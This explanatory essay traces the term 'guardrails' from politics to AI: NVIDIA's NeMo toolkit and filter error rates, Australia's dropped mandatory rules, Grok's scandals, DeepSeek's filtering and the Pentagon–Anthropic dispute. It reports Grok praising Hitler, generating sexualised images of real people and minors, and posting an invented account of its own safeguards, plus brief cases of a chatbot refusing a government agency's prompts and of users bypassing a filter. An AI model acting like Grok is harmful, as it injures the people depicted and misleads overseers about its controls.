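# The word "guardrails" in debates about AI safety and regulation

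## Where the word came from, and the software sold under it

In debates about artificial intelligence, a guardrail is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on what its makers and users may do with it. The word has no settled technical meaning. Since about 2023, journalists, politicians and companies have applied it to software that blocks a chatbot's answers, training that makes a chatbot decline certain requests, contract terms and legislation. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. By September 2026 the usage was common enough that Adria Hunter titled an article *AI Guardrails Are the New Black* for Intelligize, a research service for public companies and law firms.

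### From the roadside to the chatbot

A guardrail is literally a railing, especially the barrier along a dangerous stretch of highway. Merriam-Webster's *guardrail* entry dates the word to 1860 and defines only the physical object. But in May 2026, the four press sentences beneath that definition were all about other subjects: Spain's far right, the electricity demand of data centres, Senate Democrats' proposals on consumer protection and data privacy, and police use of facial recognition.

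In American politics, "guardrails" is a figure of speech for the norms that restrain people's behavior. In March 1993 the *Wall Street Journal* published an editorial by Daniel Henninger, headlined "No Guardrails", which lamented the loss of self-restraint. Henninger thought this loss had begun in August 1968, when protesters fought in the streets around the Democratic convention in Chicago. Thirty years after the editorial, his colleague Hennessey (2023) reported in *No Guardrails* that the paper's opinion staff still used the headline as shorthand for decaying social norms. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt made the metaphor more precise in *How Democracies Die* (2018). They used "soft guardrails of American democracy" to mean two unwritten norms, mutual toleration (rival parties accept each other as legitimate) and forbearance (politicians hold back from using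 their legal powers to the full). Such norms last only as long as powerful people keep to them.

Engineers used the word for something stricter, a rule enforced by software. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Control Tower, which lets a company's central IT staff set rules for every account the company holds. In April 2021 AWS called these rules guardrails, some mandatory and some elective. By September 2022 it was writing "controls, also known as guardrails", and later AWS documentation defines a "control" as a high-level rule for the whole environment. AWS's guides differ on how the two words relate. Its reference for programmers treats them as synonyms, while another guide, *Controls*, defines a guardrail as the technical implementation of a control. Under either name, a preventive rule stops a forbidden change to an account, and a detective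 one reports it.

People applied the word to generative AI (systems that produce text or images) before ChatGPT was released. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a free program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The blogger Andy Baio, in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022), wrote that it came "without any of the guardrails and content filters of its predecessors", though it did include a classifier for indecent images that any user could switch off. Two months later Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* drew the same contrast in plainer terms. *A Coming-Out Party for Stable Diffusion Image Generator and Generative A.I.* quotes him as writing that other image generators have "strict rules" and Stable Diffusion has "only a basic safety filter".

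In a 2024 blog post, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson recalled that by 2023 guardrails on chatbots "were all the rage". *Science* had asked Bryson to review *Guardrails: Guiding Human Decisions in the Age of AI*, by Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger. Bryson had expected the book to be at least partly about chatbot guardrails, but it was about how societies steer human decisions. In Bryson's account, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger insist that guardrails differ from walls because a person can climb over or even move them, and so keeps the power to choose. Bryson thought the description fitted chatbots too, since their guardrails nudge a model towards acceptable output but cannot guarantee it. Bryson worried that corporations increasingly build software with limits that nobody can bend.

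Lozada (2026), in *Guardrails Won’t Deter Trump. But You Might*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Lozada, a *New York Times* columnist, calls "guardrails" the most overused metaphor of Donald Trump's second term and complains that it risks "reducing the rest of us to spectators". The image implies that some wise person long ago inspected the road and put the barriers where they belong, so citizens need do nothing. For Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, the driver is the person the rail guides, who keeps some freedom, while for Lozada the driver is a president and the public looks on. Talk of AI guardrails is mostly closer to Lozada's version, since the driver is a machine or the company behind it, and the people the rail is meant to protect rarely had a say in where it went.

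### What the word covers

Current definitions of "guardrails" differ in how much they include. IBM's Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, include policies, technical controls and monitoring across data, models, applications and infrastructure, and add governance as a "zeroth" guardrail. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, use the word only for filters placed around a system. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, defines a runtime guardrail as a mechanism that intervenes while a system is working to allow, deny, delay, escalate or alter an action, which excludes governance documents. Five mechanisms account for most of what people call guardrails.

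Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer gathers a large set of requests and responses, has people (or another model) rate them, and adjusts the model's internal parameters until it tends to decline certain requests. The limit is then part of the model, and a business that builds on the model cannot easily alter it.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company puts in front of everything the user writes. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) treats this as the usual way to build a guardrail, with instructions to be respectful and honest and to avoid biased content, and holds that such prompts "force" the model to comply. dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026), the record of an argument among staff at a British digital agency, puts the contrary view: an instruction in capital letters is still a request, and nobody knows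 how likely it is to fail, whereas a broken motorway barrier is there for anyone to see. On this point dxw is closer to the engineering. The model processes the system prompt as more text, which makes some outputs likelier and others less likely and rules nothing out. (The same staff also made the case for keeping the word: real railings corrode and people climb over them, and the term is too common to dislodge.)

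A filter is separate software that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. It may be a list of banned words or a second model that scores text for abuse, and it can block a reply that the first model has already written. Some filters redirect requests instead of blocking them. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the "extra guardrails" that Techdirt described included a check that moved suspicious requests to a different model.

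The other two mechanisms act on people. A usage policy is a company's written terms on what customers may do with its model, which the company enforces by closing accounts or going to court. A law also sets terms, but the state enforces them, as it would have enforced the "mandatory guardrails" that Australia's government proposed. Policies and laws can't block a model's output, but they can cover conduct that filters don't detect. Confusing the mechanisms matters in practice because, as Koch points out, an organisation can fully satisfy a governance standard while the AI system it runs has no working controls.

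Most uses of the word can be sorted by who sets the limit and how, what harm it is meant to prevent, and what happens when it fails.

### NeMo Guardrails

The most literal use of the word is as the name of a product. In 2023 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, published a free toolkit for putting limits on chatbots. *NeMo Guardrails*, a paper by its engineers Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), describes how the toolkit works. NVIDIA supplies the software, and developers at the business that runs the chatbot write the rules in Colang, a small programming language that mixes English with Python. Rebedea and colleagues call these rules "programmable" rails, to distinguish them from the "embedded" ones that a model acquires in training. Some of the harms the rules are meant to prevent are matters of safety, such as abusive or illegal content and jailbreaks (inputs that get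 a model to do what its maker meant it to refuse). Others are commercial, such as a bank's assistant inventing a fee or discussing an election.

Suppose a customer of such a bank types, "My new card still hasn't come. What should I do?"

The toolkit first checks the input by inserting the customer's message into a fixed prompt and sending it to a language model. The prompt contains a yes-or-no question about whether the instruction would make a model break its moderation policies. If the answer is yes, the customer sees a stock notice that the message breaks the rules.

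If the answer is no, the dialogue rules take over. The developers have stored sample messages, each with a short label in English. The software finds the samples closest in meaning to the customer's message and gives them to the language model, which produces a label for the new message, such as "ask about card delivery". If the developers have written a script for that label, the script sets the next step, such as asking when the customer ordered the card. If there is no script, the model generates a next step by analogy with the scripts it has seen. A question about which party to vote for could lead to a step called "inform cannot answer", and the bot would politely decline.

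The model then writes the reply, guided by the step the rules picked. The output check puts this draft into a second fixed prompt to test whether it is "legal, ethical and not harmful to any person". If it passes, the customer sees the reply. Developers can add a fact check at this point, using a language model to test whether the reply follows from a given document, such as the bank's delivery terms.

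So the software relies mostly on a language model to restrain the language model. The code that deletes a bad reply is ordinary software that behaves the same way every time, but it acts on a yes or no from a model. The labelling step can also go wrong. On 231 banking messages covering 77 kinds of request, gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, produced the expected label 38% of the time when the wording had to match exactly and 73% when the software accepted close matches. A slightly older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 77% and 82%. If the label is wrong, the customer may get the wrong script or none.

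These guardrails slow replies because steps that depend on one another have to run in sequence. Rebedea and colleagues put the cost and delay at about three times those of an unguarded reply. Krantz and Jonker's explainer for IBM lists delay among the difficulties, although earlier on the same page it likens guardrails to highway barriers because "they don't slow the car down".

Rival products implement the check in different ways. Guardrails AI, a Python library, tests a model's output against a specification that the developer writes, while Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe using a list of categories. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails is a hosted service in which customers name topics to refuse and set the strictness of ready-made filters. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) also lists offerings from OpenAI, Microsoft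 and Google, and warns that a classifier built on a language model isn't guaranteed to be reliable, because its results depend on how well that model understands the categories. In 2026, most off-the-shelf models come with some filters. The newer products and research concern agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks as well as writing text.

### How often the filters are wrong

A filter can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one, and a figure for either error means little without the other. Rebedea and colleagues measured both, using 100 ordinary prompts and 100 harmful ones chosen because people had rated them most successful at getting bad answers from a model.

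| Model and checks | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no added checks | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input check only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, both checks | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no added checks | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, both checks | about 99% | 2% |

The checks greatly improved the weaker model's results. For gpt-3.5-turbo, whose training already made it refuse 93 of the 100 harmful prompts, they stopped about six more but also blocked two harmless ones. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the samples are small. A system that missed 4% of such prompts over the long run would miss at most one in about 9% of 100-prompt tests. The harmful prompts also came from an existing collection, so they were not written to defeat these checks, as a jailbreak attempt would be. Rebedea and colleagues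 advise against using the toolkit on its own where safety is at stake, and describe its sample applications as demonstrations that need strengthening.

The even split between harmful and harmless prompts hides a further problem, because real traffic is nothing like it. Take an invented case. One request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful; the filter stops 950 and misses 50. Of the 999,000 harmless requests it blocks 9,990. That makes 10,940 blocks in all, of which about 9% are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the proportion of correct blocks is

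$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

With the figures for gpt-3.5-turbo and both checks (*s* = 0.99, *f* = 0.02), 98% of blocks are correct when half of all requests are harmful, as in the test. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, under 5% are correct. At that rate, the invented filter could block no more than about one harmless request in 1,050 if half of its blocks were to be correct.

Operators can adjust the trade-off between missing harmful requests and blocking safe ones, but they cannot eliminate it. Krantz and Jonker explain that such a filter has an adjustable threshold. A low setting catches more harmful content but also flags more safe content, and a high one does the reverse. Where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Wrongly blocking 9,990 requests may be acceptable to stop 950 harmful ones if each block only means that a bank customer has to rephrase a question.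 It may not be if a block cuts someone off from medical information, or if staff must review every case by hand.

Some failures do not show up in either error rate because the filter was not built to detect them. Burt and colleagues, whose company sells AI risk management and so has an interest in the point, give the example of plausible but wrong financial advice. It contains no banned word and passes every check for abuse, yet the company that runs the chatbot may be liable for it just as if an employee had given it. A chatbot that treats customers differently by race could also go undetected. Burt and colleagues recommend that a company's lawyers ask which risks the guardrails leave out, what evidence there is that they work, and what other controls exist.

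When an agent's filter misses something, the result can be a payment or a deleted file. Koch cites research in which models that were safe in text were not reliably safe when they used tools. ToolSafe, one of the systems Koch reviews, checks each step before the agent takes it. Under attack, it cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average, while the agents completed about 10% more of their harmless tasks. Both results are encouraging, but about a third of the harmful calls remained, and the number of tasks completed does not measure how many harmless steps the check blocked.

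Koch advises saving such checks for rules that need little judgement. In Koch's example, a company uses an agent to buy supplies. Software can enforce a rule that any purchase above 5,000 euros needs a person's approval, because the amount is known before the order goes out. Software has no such definite test for whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, so Koch assigns that rule to the system's designers, periodic audits and human review.

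## Governments adopt the word: Australia's "mandatory guardrails"

Politicians took up the word in 2023, and they mostly meant rules for companies. That spring Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, was working on standards for generative AI that began with four "guardrails". The Washington Examiner's *Getting smart on artificial intelligence*, which draws on a report by Axios, lists what companies would have to do: identify who had trained an algorithm and for what audience, disclose its data sources, explain how it produces its responses, and keep to strong, transparent ethical boundaries. The first three require only disclosure, and the fourth, the only one that would restrict an AI system, is the vaguest. Will Rinehart, of the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, told the paper that OpenAI was already implementing nearly all of them. He thought the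 effort was misplaced and that a privacy law would be more useful. But making the guardrails law might still have changed something, since neither OpenAI nor its competitors had to follow them.

In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered that September, the president of the European Commission quoted a warning from hundreds of AI developers and academics that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She then called for a global framework with three pillars: "guardrails, governance and guiding innovation". Governance included an international scientific panel like the one on climate change, and guiding innovation included opening Europe's supercomputers to start-ups. Under guardrails she named the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation, but did not explain how it would make extinction less likely. Much of that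 law resembles consumer protection, with duties for companies whose software sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. The final version, passed in 2024, also has rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which are closer to the concern in the warning.

Australia's government turned the word into a numbered list, proposed to make the list law, and then gave up the idea.

### The ten duties

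In January 2024, after a public consultation, the government concluded that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. On 5 September it published two lists of ten guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) was for any organisation that cared to follow it. The department's proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), set out a compulsory version for anyone developing or using AI in "high-risk settings". They would have had to:

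1. publish an accountability process, including who is responsible for what;
2. run a process for finding and reducing risks;
3. secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee it and step in;
6. tell people when AI is deciding about them or talking to them, and label AI-generated content;
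7. give the people it affects a way to challenge the outcome;
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. carry out a "conformity assessment" to certify that they have complied.

The first nine items on the voluntary list are much the same as those on the proposed mandatory list. The tenth asks organisations to consult the people their systems affect, replacing the mandatory item that would have required companies to demonstrate that they had met the other nine. *The 10 guardrails*, the department's guide to the voluntary list, repeatedly uses the word "must", although it says the standard "does not create new legal duties".

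An organisation would have decided whether a use was high-risk by considering the possible harm to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to particular groups, and to society as a whole, and how severe and widespread that harm might be. Software that judges job applicants from their CVs would have counted as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not have. The department leaned towards these principles over a fixed list of uses like the EU's, because a list might catch harmless systems.

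It also proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model, because nobody can foresee all its uses. Developers would have had to test these models for dangerous capabilities and tell the government when they trained the largest and potentially most dangerous ones. The department's reasons for acting ranged from biased recruitment software to "catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation". It also discussed humans losing control of AI, but called the likelihood unclear. One list was thus meant to address both AI ethics and catastrophic risk, as in von der Leyen's speech, but a few of the Australian duties were specific to catastrophic risk.

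### A CV scanner under the proposal

Suppose an Australian retailer buys a CV scanner from a software company. The department would call the software company the "developer" and the retailer the "deployer".

Before selling the scanner, the software company would have had to trace the scanner's training data and check it for bias. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental hiring program that favoured men. The company would then have tested the scanner against measures suited to its purpose, perhaps including whether equally qualified men and women received similar scores. It would have recorded the design, the tests and the known limitations, told the retailer what it needed to know to use the scanner properly, and completed the conformity assessment. The department left open whether companies could assess themselves or would need an outside body or a regulator to do it.

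The retailer would have named someone to be responsible for the scanner and trained the staff who oversaw it to interpret its scores. It would have told applicants that AI was involved in the decision and given them a way to complain. If problems appeared, it would have had to report them to the software company. If either firm retrained the scanner, it might have needed a new assessment.

The proposal set no maximum gap between men's and women's scores. It required companies to eliminate risks where they could and contain the rest, using measures of their own choice that were proportionate to the danger.

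The department also did not say how large any fine would be. Enforcement depended on which of three legal options the government chose. It could add the duties to existing laws, sector by sector, or pass a framework act whose terms would take effect only when other laws referred to them. Under both options, existing regulators would have used the powers and penalties they already had. The third option was a new AI Act with its own enforcement regime and an independent regulator. Working sector by sector would have been familiar to businesses but would have left gaps, because many existing laws allow no checks before a product's release. A new act would have covered the whole economy but might have duplicated other rules. The government never chose an option, so no company faced a penalty for breaching a mandatory guardrail.

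The retailer is still subject to other laws. *The legal landscape for AI in Australia*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that anti-discrimination law may apply if a system's outputs disproportionately affect people because of a protected attribute, and that privacy law sets accuracy standards for personal information. But an applicant generally has to show that something went wrong to get a remedy. In 2024 the department listed this as a weakness of existing law, because people need to know how a company used AI before they can establish harm. Someone who never learns that software rejected their application is unlikely to sue. The duties to inform people, hear complaints and keep records would have supplied some of the missing evidence.

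### How the proposal ended

*Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the consultation closed on 4 October 2024 and that the government had published 275 submissions within two weeks. Not all businesses opposed the plan. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), the Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, supported "clear, risk-based regulations" but wanted them flexible enough to allow innovation. *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, by the payments industry's association, AusPayNet, gave the framework general support. The department had already acknowledged one likely complaint, that record-keeping could be a major burden for small firms.

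The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, raised a more basic objection. Its interim report of August 2025 called for a pause on the mandatory guardrails, according to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*. The final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), says the government should first ask how much risk each use of AI adds to what existed before, and whether existing law covers it. If it doesn't, the government should adapt that law or write a rule that applies to any technology. Rules specific to AI are "a last resort", and the Commission put both the EU's AI Act and the guardrails proposal in that category.

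The Commission's main concern was growth. It thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, with considerable uncertainty, and feared that poorly designed regulation would hold this back. But the figure doesn't estimate how much of that gain the ten duties would have prevented. The Commission and the department also disagreed less than it may seem, because one of the department's three routes was to put the duties into existing laws, which is fairly close to the Commission's preference for adapting those laws where they fall short.

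The department replaced the voluntary list first. On 21 October 2025 it published its Guidance for AI Adoption, which turned the ten guardrails into six "essential practices". The department described the guidance as an updated and simplified development of the standard.

The government dropped the mandatory list on 2 December, when it released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). The Plan, as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, said the government would instead "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks". Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*, called this "a major reversal". In September 2024 the department had reported that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, but in the Plan's chapter *Keep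 Australians safe* it described the country's legal frameworks as strong. The government's priorities had probably changed more than the law had. Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) describes a plan focused on attracting investment in data centres, and Goldenfein and colleagues thought that avoiding big legal changes made sense given the Plan's main goal.

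The Plan included an AI Safety Institute, for which the Australian Government committed A$29.9 million. The institute is meant to monitor and test AI, share its findings and support regulators. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the institute was still recruiting and the government had scrapped a separate plan for an advisory body of AI experts. It also reports a warning from the AI researcher Toby Walsh that the country's lack of guardrails left young people at risk of being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". The department had switched to the word "practices", but critics still used "guardrails" for what was missing. Ministers restated the Plan's approach in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence Government response* (2026), a copy of which dates from April.

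### Guardrails or leashes?

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the law professor Coglianese and the computer scientist Crum argue that "guardrails" is the wrong word for good AI regulation. A guardrail is fixed, so its legal equivalent is a bright-line rule that bans a use of AI or prescribes how developers must build a system or how well it must perform. To write such a rule, a regulator has to know in advance which uses will be safe, and they argue that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for that. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by postcode, and the ban may even keep developers from discovering it. They add that an AI system needs constant attention, whereas a highway guardrail protects drivers with nobody watching it.

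Coglianese and Crum prefer the image of a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end. The legal equivalent is what they call management-based regulation. A firm must plan how to find and reduce its own risks, carry out the plan, check the results and revise it, and regulators or auditors may inspect the records. This has worked elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after similar rules for food. AI may be a harder case, because a biased shortlist is harder to detect than a toxic emission. Coglianese and Crum don't reject fixed rules altogether, and suggest that a regulation might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks how to commit self-harm. They also point out that the EU's AI Act mixes the two methods, banning some uses outright and requiring continuous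 risk management for others.

By this test, nearly all of the Australian guardrails were leashes. The department wanted companies to set up processes for accountability, risk, data, testing, oversight and complaints, but let them decide most of what those processes contained. It wrote that mandatory guardrails "must be flexible and adaptable", the same two adjectives Coglianese and Crum use for leashes. A few requirements were fixed. For instance, training data could not contain child sexual abuse material, and companies had to tell people when they were dealing with AI. Certification before release would have been a firm barrier, but companies would mainly have been certifying that they had followed suitable procedures.

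So Coglianese and Crum's objection applies to the name of the Australian proposal and hardly at all to its contents. They say people often mislabel other new AI policies as guardrails in the same way. In Australia the label may have done some harm, since "mandatory guardrails" suggests rigid limits on the technology, and the industry association asked for flexibility that the department had already promised.

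A company can complete every procedure a leash requires and still run a bad system, a weakness Koch identified in governance standards generally. The Productivity Commission similarly says that compliance with Australian privacy law can become a "tick box" exercise, and it wants rules that aim at outcomes. Anti-discrimination law already works more like that, because it forbids a result whatever procedures the company followed. In Coglianese and Crum's terms, this is closer to a guardrail than most of the department's list was, so Australia arguably still had guardrails after it dropped the leashes on that list.

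The answers to the four questions differ for the two lists and for the existing law on which Australia now relies.

| | Voluntary standard | Proposed mandatory guardrails | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | The department, for organisations that choose to follow it | Parliament, with companies choosing most of the measures | Parliament, with courts and regulators applying the law |
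| By what mechanism? | Published guidance | Duties to test, document and certify, mostly before harm occurs | General rules, such as those against discrimination, mostly applied after harm occurs |
| Against what harm? | Harm to people, groups and society from an organisation's use of AI | Everything from unfair hiring to catastrophic misuse | Harms that each law already covers |
| What happens when it fails? | No penalty under the standard | Action by a regulator, with penalties never settled | A complaint, lawsuit or regulator's action, if someone can show a breach |

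## Chatbot scandals, censorship and the Pentagon

Australia's government used "guardrails" for duties it might impose on companies. Journalists also use the word for whatever a company does to restrain its own product, usually after the restraint has failed or a customer wants it removed. Two of the best-known cases are the chatbot Grok and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They involved quite different kinds of restraint.

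### Grok's instructions

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has an account on Musk's social network, X, where it replies publicly to anyone who addresses it. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments there, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that shortly before, over the 4 July weekend, xAI had updated Grok's published system prompt to tell the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The company blamed a different set of instructions. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it said that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions on how to treat users' posts, and that these were live for 16 hours. According to Dataconomy, they included "tell it like it is"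 and "reflect the tone and context of the post". A bot that matches the tone of the posts it answers will give bigoted replies to bigoted posts, which fits Musk's complaint that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

On either account, the problem was what xAI told the model to do, and no barrier failed. The company's first remedy sounds like a filter on the bot's output rather than a change to those instructions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a post in which xAI said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The company later removed the old instructions and rewrote the surrounding software.

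Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, doubted that such measures would be enough. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports Ringer's guess that the posts came from an early release of xAI's next model, Grok 4. If so, fixing the problem would probably require retraining the model, and filters and prompt changes were "Band-Aids". xAI later attributed the posts to the chatbot's instructions instead, but only xAI could check that explanation. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model with firmer refusal training would probably not have praised Hitler just because its instructions told it to match the tone of a post.

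### The altered photographs

In the last days of 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women with requests such as "put her in a bikini". Grok generated the images and posted them publicly, including some of children. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, gives a total of about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, or about three a second, with 23,000 of them probably showing minors.

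Early news reports suggested that Grok's guardrails had failed, and some of their evidence came from Grok itself. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) quotes the bot's account as saying it had "identified lapses in safeguards". But a chatbot has no special knowledge of the filters around it. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that a user had asked Grok to write its "apology", and that xAI itself had been silent for days.

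xAI's next steps suggest that there had been few guardrails to fail. It first limited image generation and editing. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that on 14 January the company announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from putting real people into bikinis and other revealing clothes. If that block was new in January, it was either missing or much weaker in December. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, described the measures as an attempt to rein in "Spicy Mode", a setting xAI had built for sexual content. xAI's usage policy did prohibit sexualised images of children, but its filter was too weak to enforce that rule, and Spicy Mode encouraged something close to what the rule prohibited.

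Other companies had stronger filters. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in tests by WIRED, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the problematic prompts, while Google's Gemini rejected one and carried out another. The tests used too few prompts to estimate an error rate, but they show that such requests could be blocked.

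In January, without waiting for xAI to improve its filters, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. The European Union went further and changed its law to ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban took effect that month. In Coglianese and Crum's terms, the ban is a guardrail rather than a leash.

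Before the ban, xAI had set the limits in both Grok episodes. In July 2025 it used a system prompt, which failed to prevent hate speech. xAI apologized, and Grok was offline for a few days. In the winter it relied on a usage policy and a weak filter to protect the people in the photographs. When those failed, xAI faced consequences from outside the company, including a lawsuit from Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, after explicit deepfakes of her appeared on X.

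### Guardrails or censorship?

xAI's instruction about "politically incorrect" claims reflected a common complaint on the American right, that other companies restrain their chatbots in a left-wing direction. Two weeks after Grok's posts, on 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. One is "truth-seeking", which means giving accurate answers to factual questions and admitting uncertainty. The other is "ideological neutrality", which means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them.

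Suppliers can show that they comply by disclosing, for example, the system prompt or evaluation results. If an agency cancels a contract because a supplier broke the principles and did not fix the breach, the supplier must pay for removing the model. The order covers only what the government buys. It also replaces one limit with another, since a company that retrains its model to keep a federal customer is restraining it to a standard the government chose.

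In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, the philosopher Kevin Mills (2024) makes a more general case against company limits, whichever side they favour. He defines guardrails as "restrictions on functionality that prevent people from misusing their technologies", which means somebody has to decide what counts as misuse. He argues that companies do not properly respect their users' freedom if they may restrict their products for any reason they like. He would allow restrictions that prevent accidental misuse or stop people from violating other people's rights, provided that the restriction is proportionate. Mills thinks protecting users' freedom justifies letting some people use the technology in ways others dislike.

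Mills grants that some restrictions are morally required. A company that gives the public a tool for undressing strangers in photographs shares the blame for what follows, and his second reason plainly covers this case. Hate speech is harder to place because countries disagree about whether it violates anyone's rights. German law, for example, punishes some speech that the US Constitution protects. Grok's posts also appeared on an account that xAI ran, so a filter there restrains what the company publishes at least as much as it restrains the user.

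Much the same mechanisms are called "guardrails" in some cases and "censorship" in others, as we would expect if the words were just approving and disapproving names for one thing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, reporters found that its chatbot would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and they called this censorship. In WIRED's *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works*, Zeyi Yang (2025) distinguished two layers. In DeepSeek's own app, the model would start a long answer about how China treats journalists, then the text would vanish and a suggestion to talk about maths or coding would replace it. This is an output filter, like the one NVIDIA's toolkit puts around a bank's chatbot. People who ran the model on their own computers avoided the filter but still got answers that leaned towards the Chinese government's line, because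 that slant came from training.

Chinese products use the same engineering as Western ones, but for different purposes. Chinese regulations require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square fails both of Mills's tests, because it neither prevents an accident nor protects anybody's rights, whereas a block on undressing people in photographs passes the second. People who call the refusal censorship and the block a guardrail are judging their purposes, and they can defend that judgement. The two words also overlap only partly. "Censorship" fits limits on what people may say, read or see, but it hardly fits a limit on what an army may do with a model, which was the subject of the largest public fight over AI guardrails in 2026.

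### Anthropic's two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

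Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the dispute a battle over "safety guardrails on its technology" and reports that Anthropic "refused to remove" them. These guardrails were terms in a usage policy, not a filter or a refusal trained into the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security work, the software can't interrupt the model and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also couldn't see how the military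 was using Claude, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a real case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some prompts. But the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his case for the two conditions mainly on what AI could safely do. He told the Pentagon that the proposals came from knowing "how these particular models behave", and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways existing law had not anticipated. He used the word "guardrails" himself in an essay that January, calling for limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

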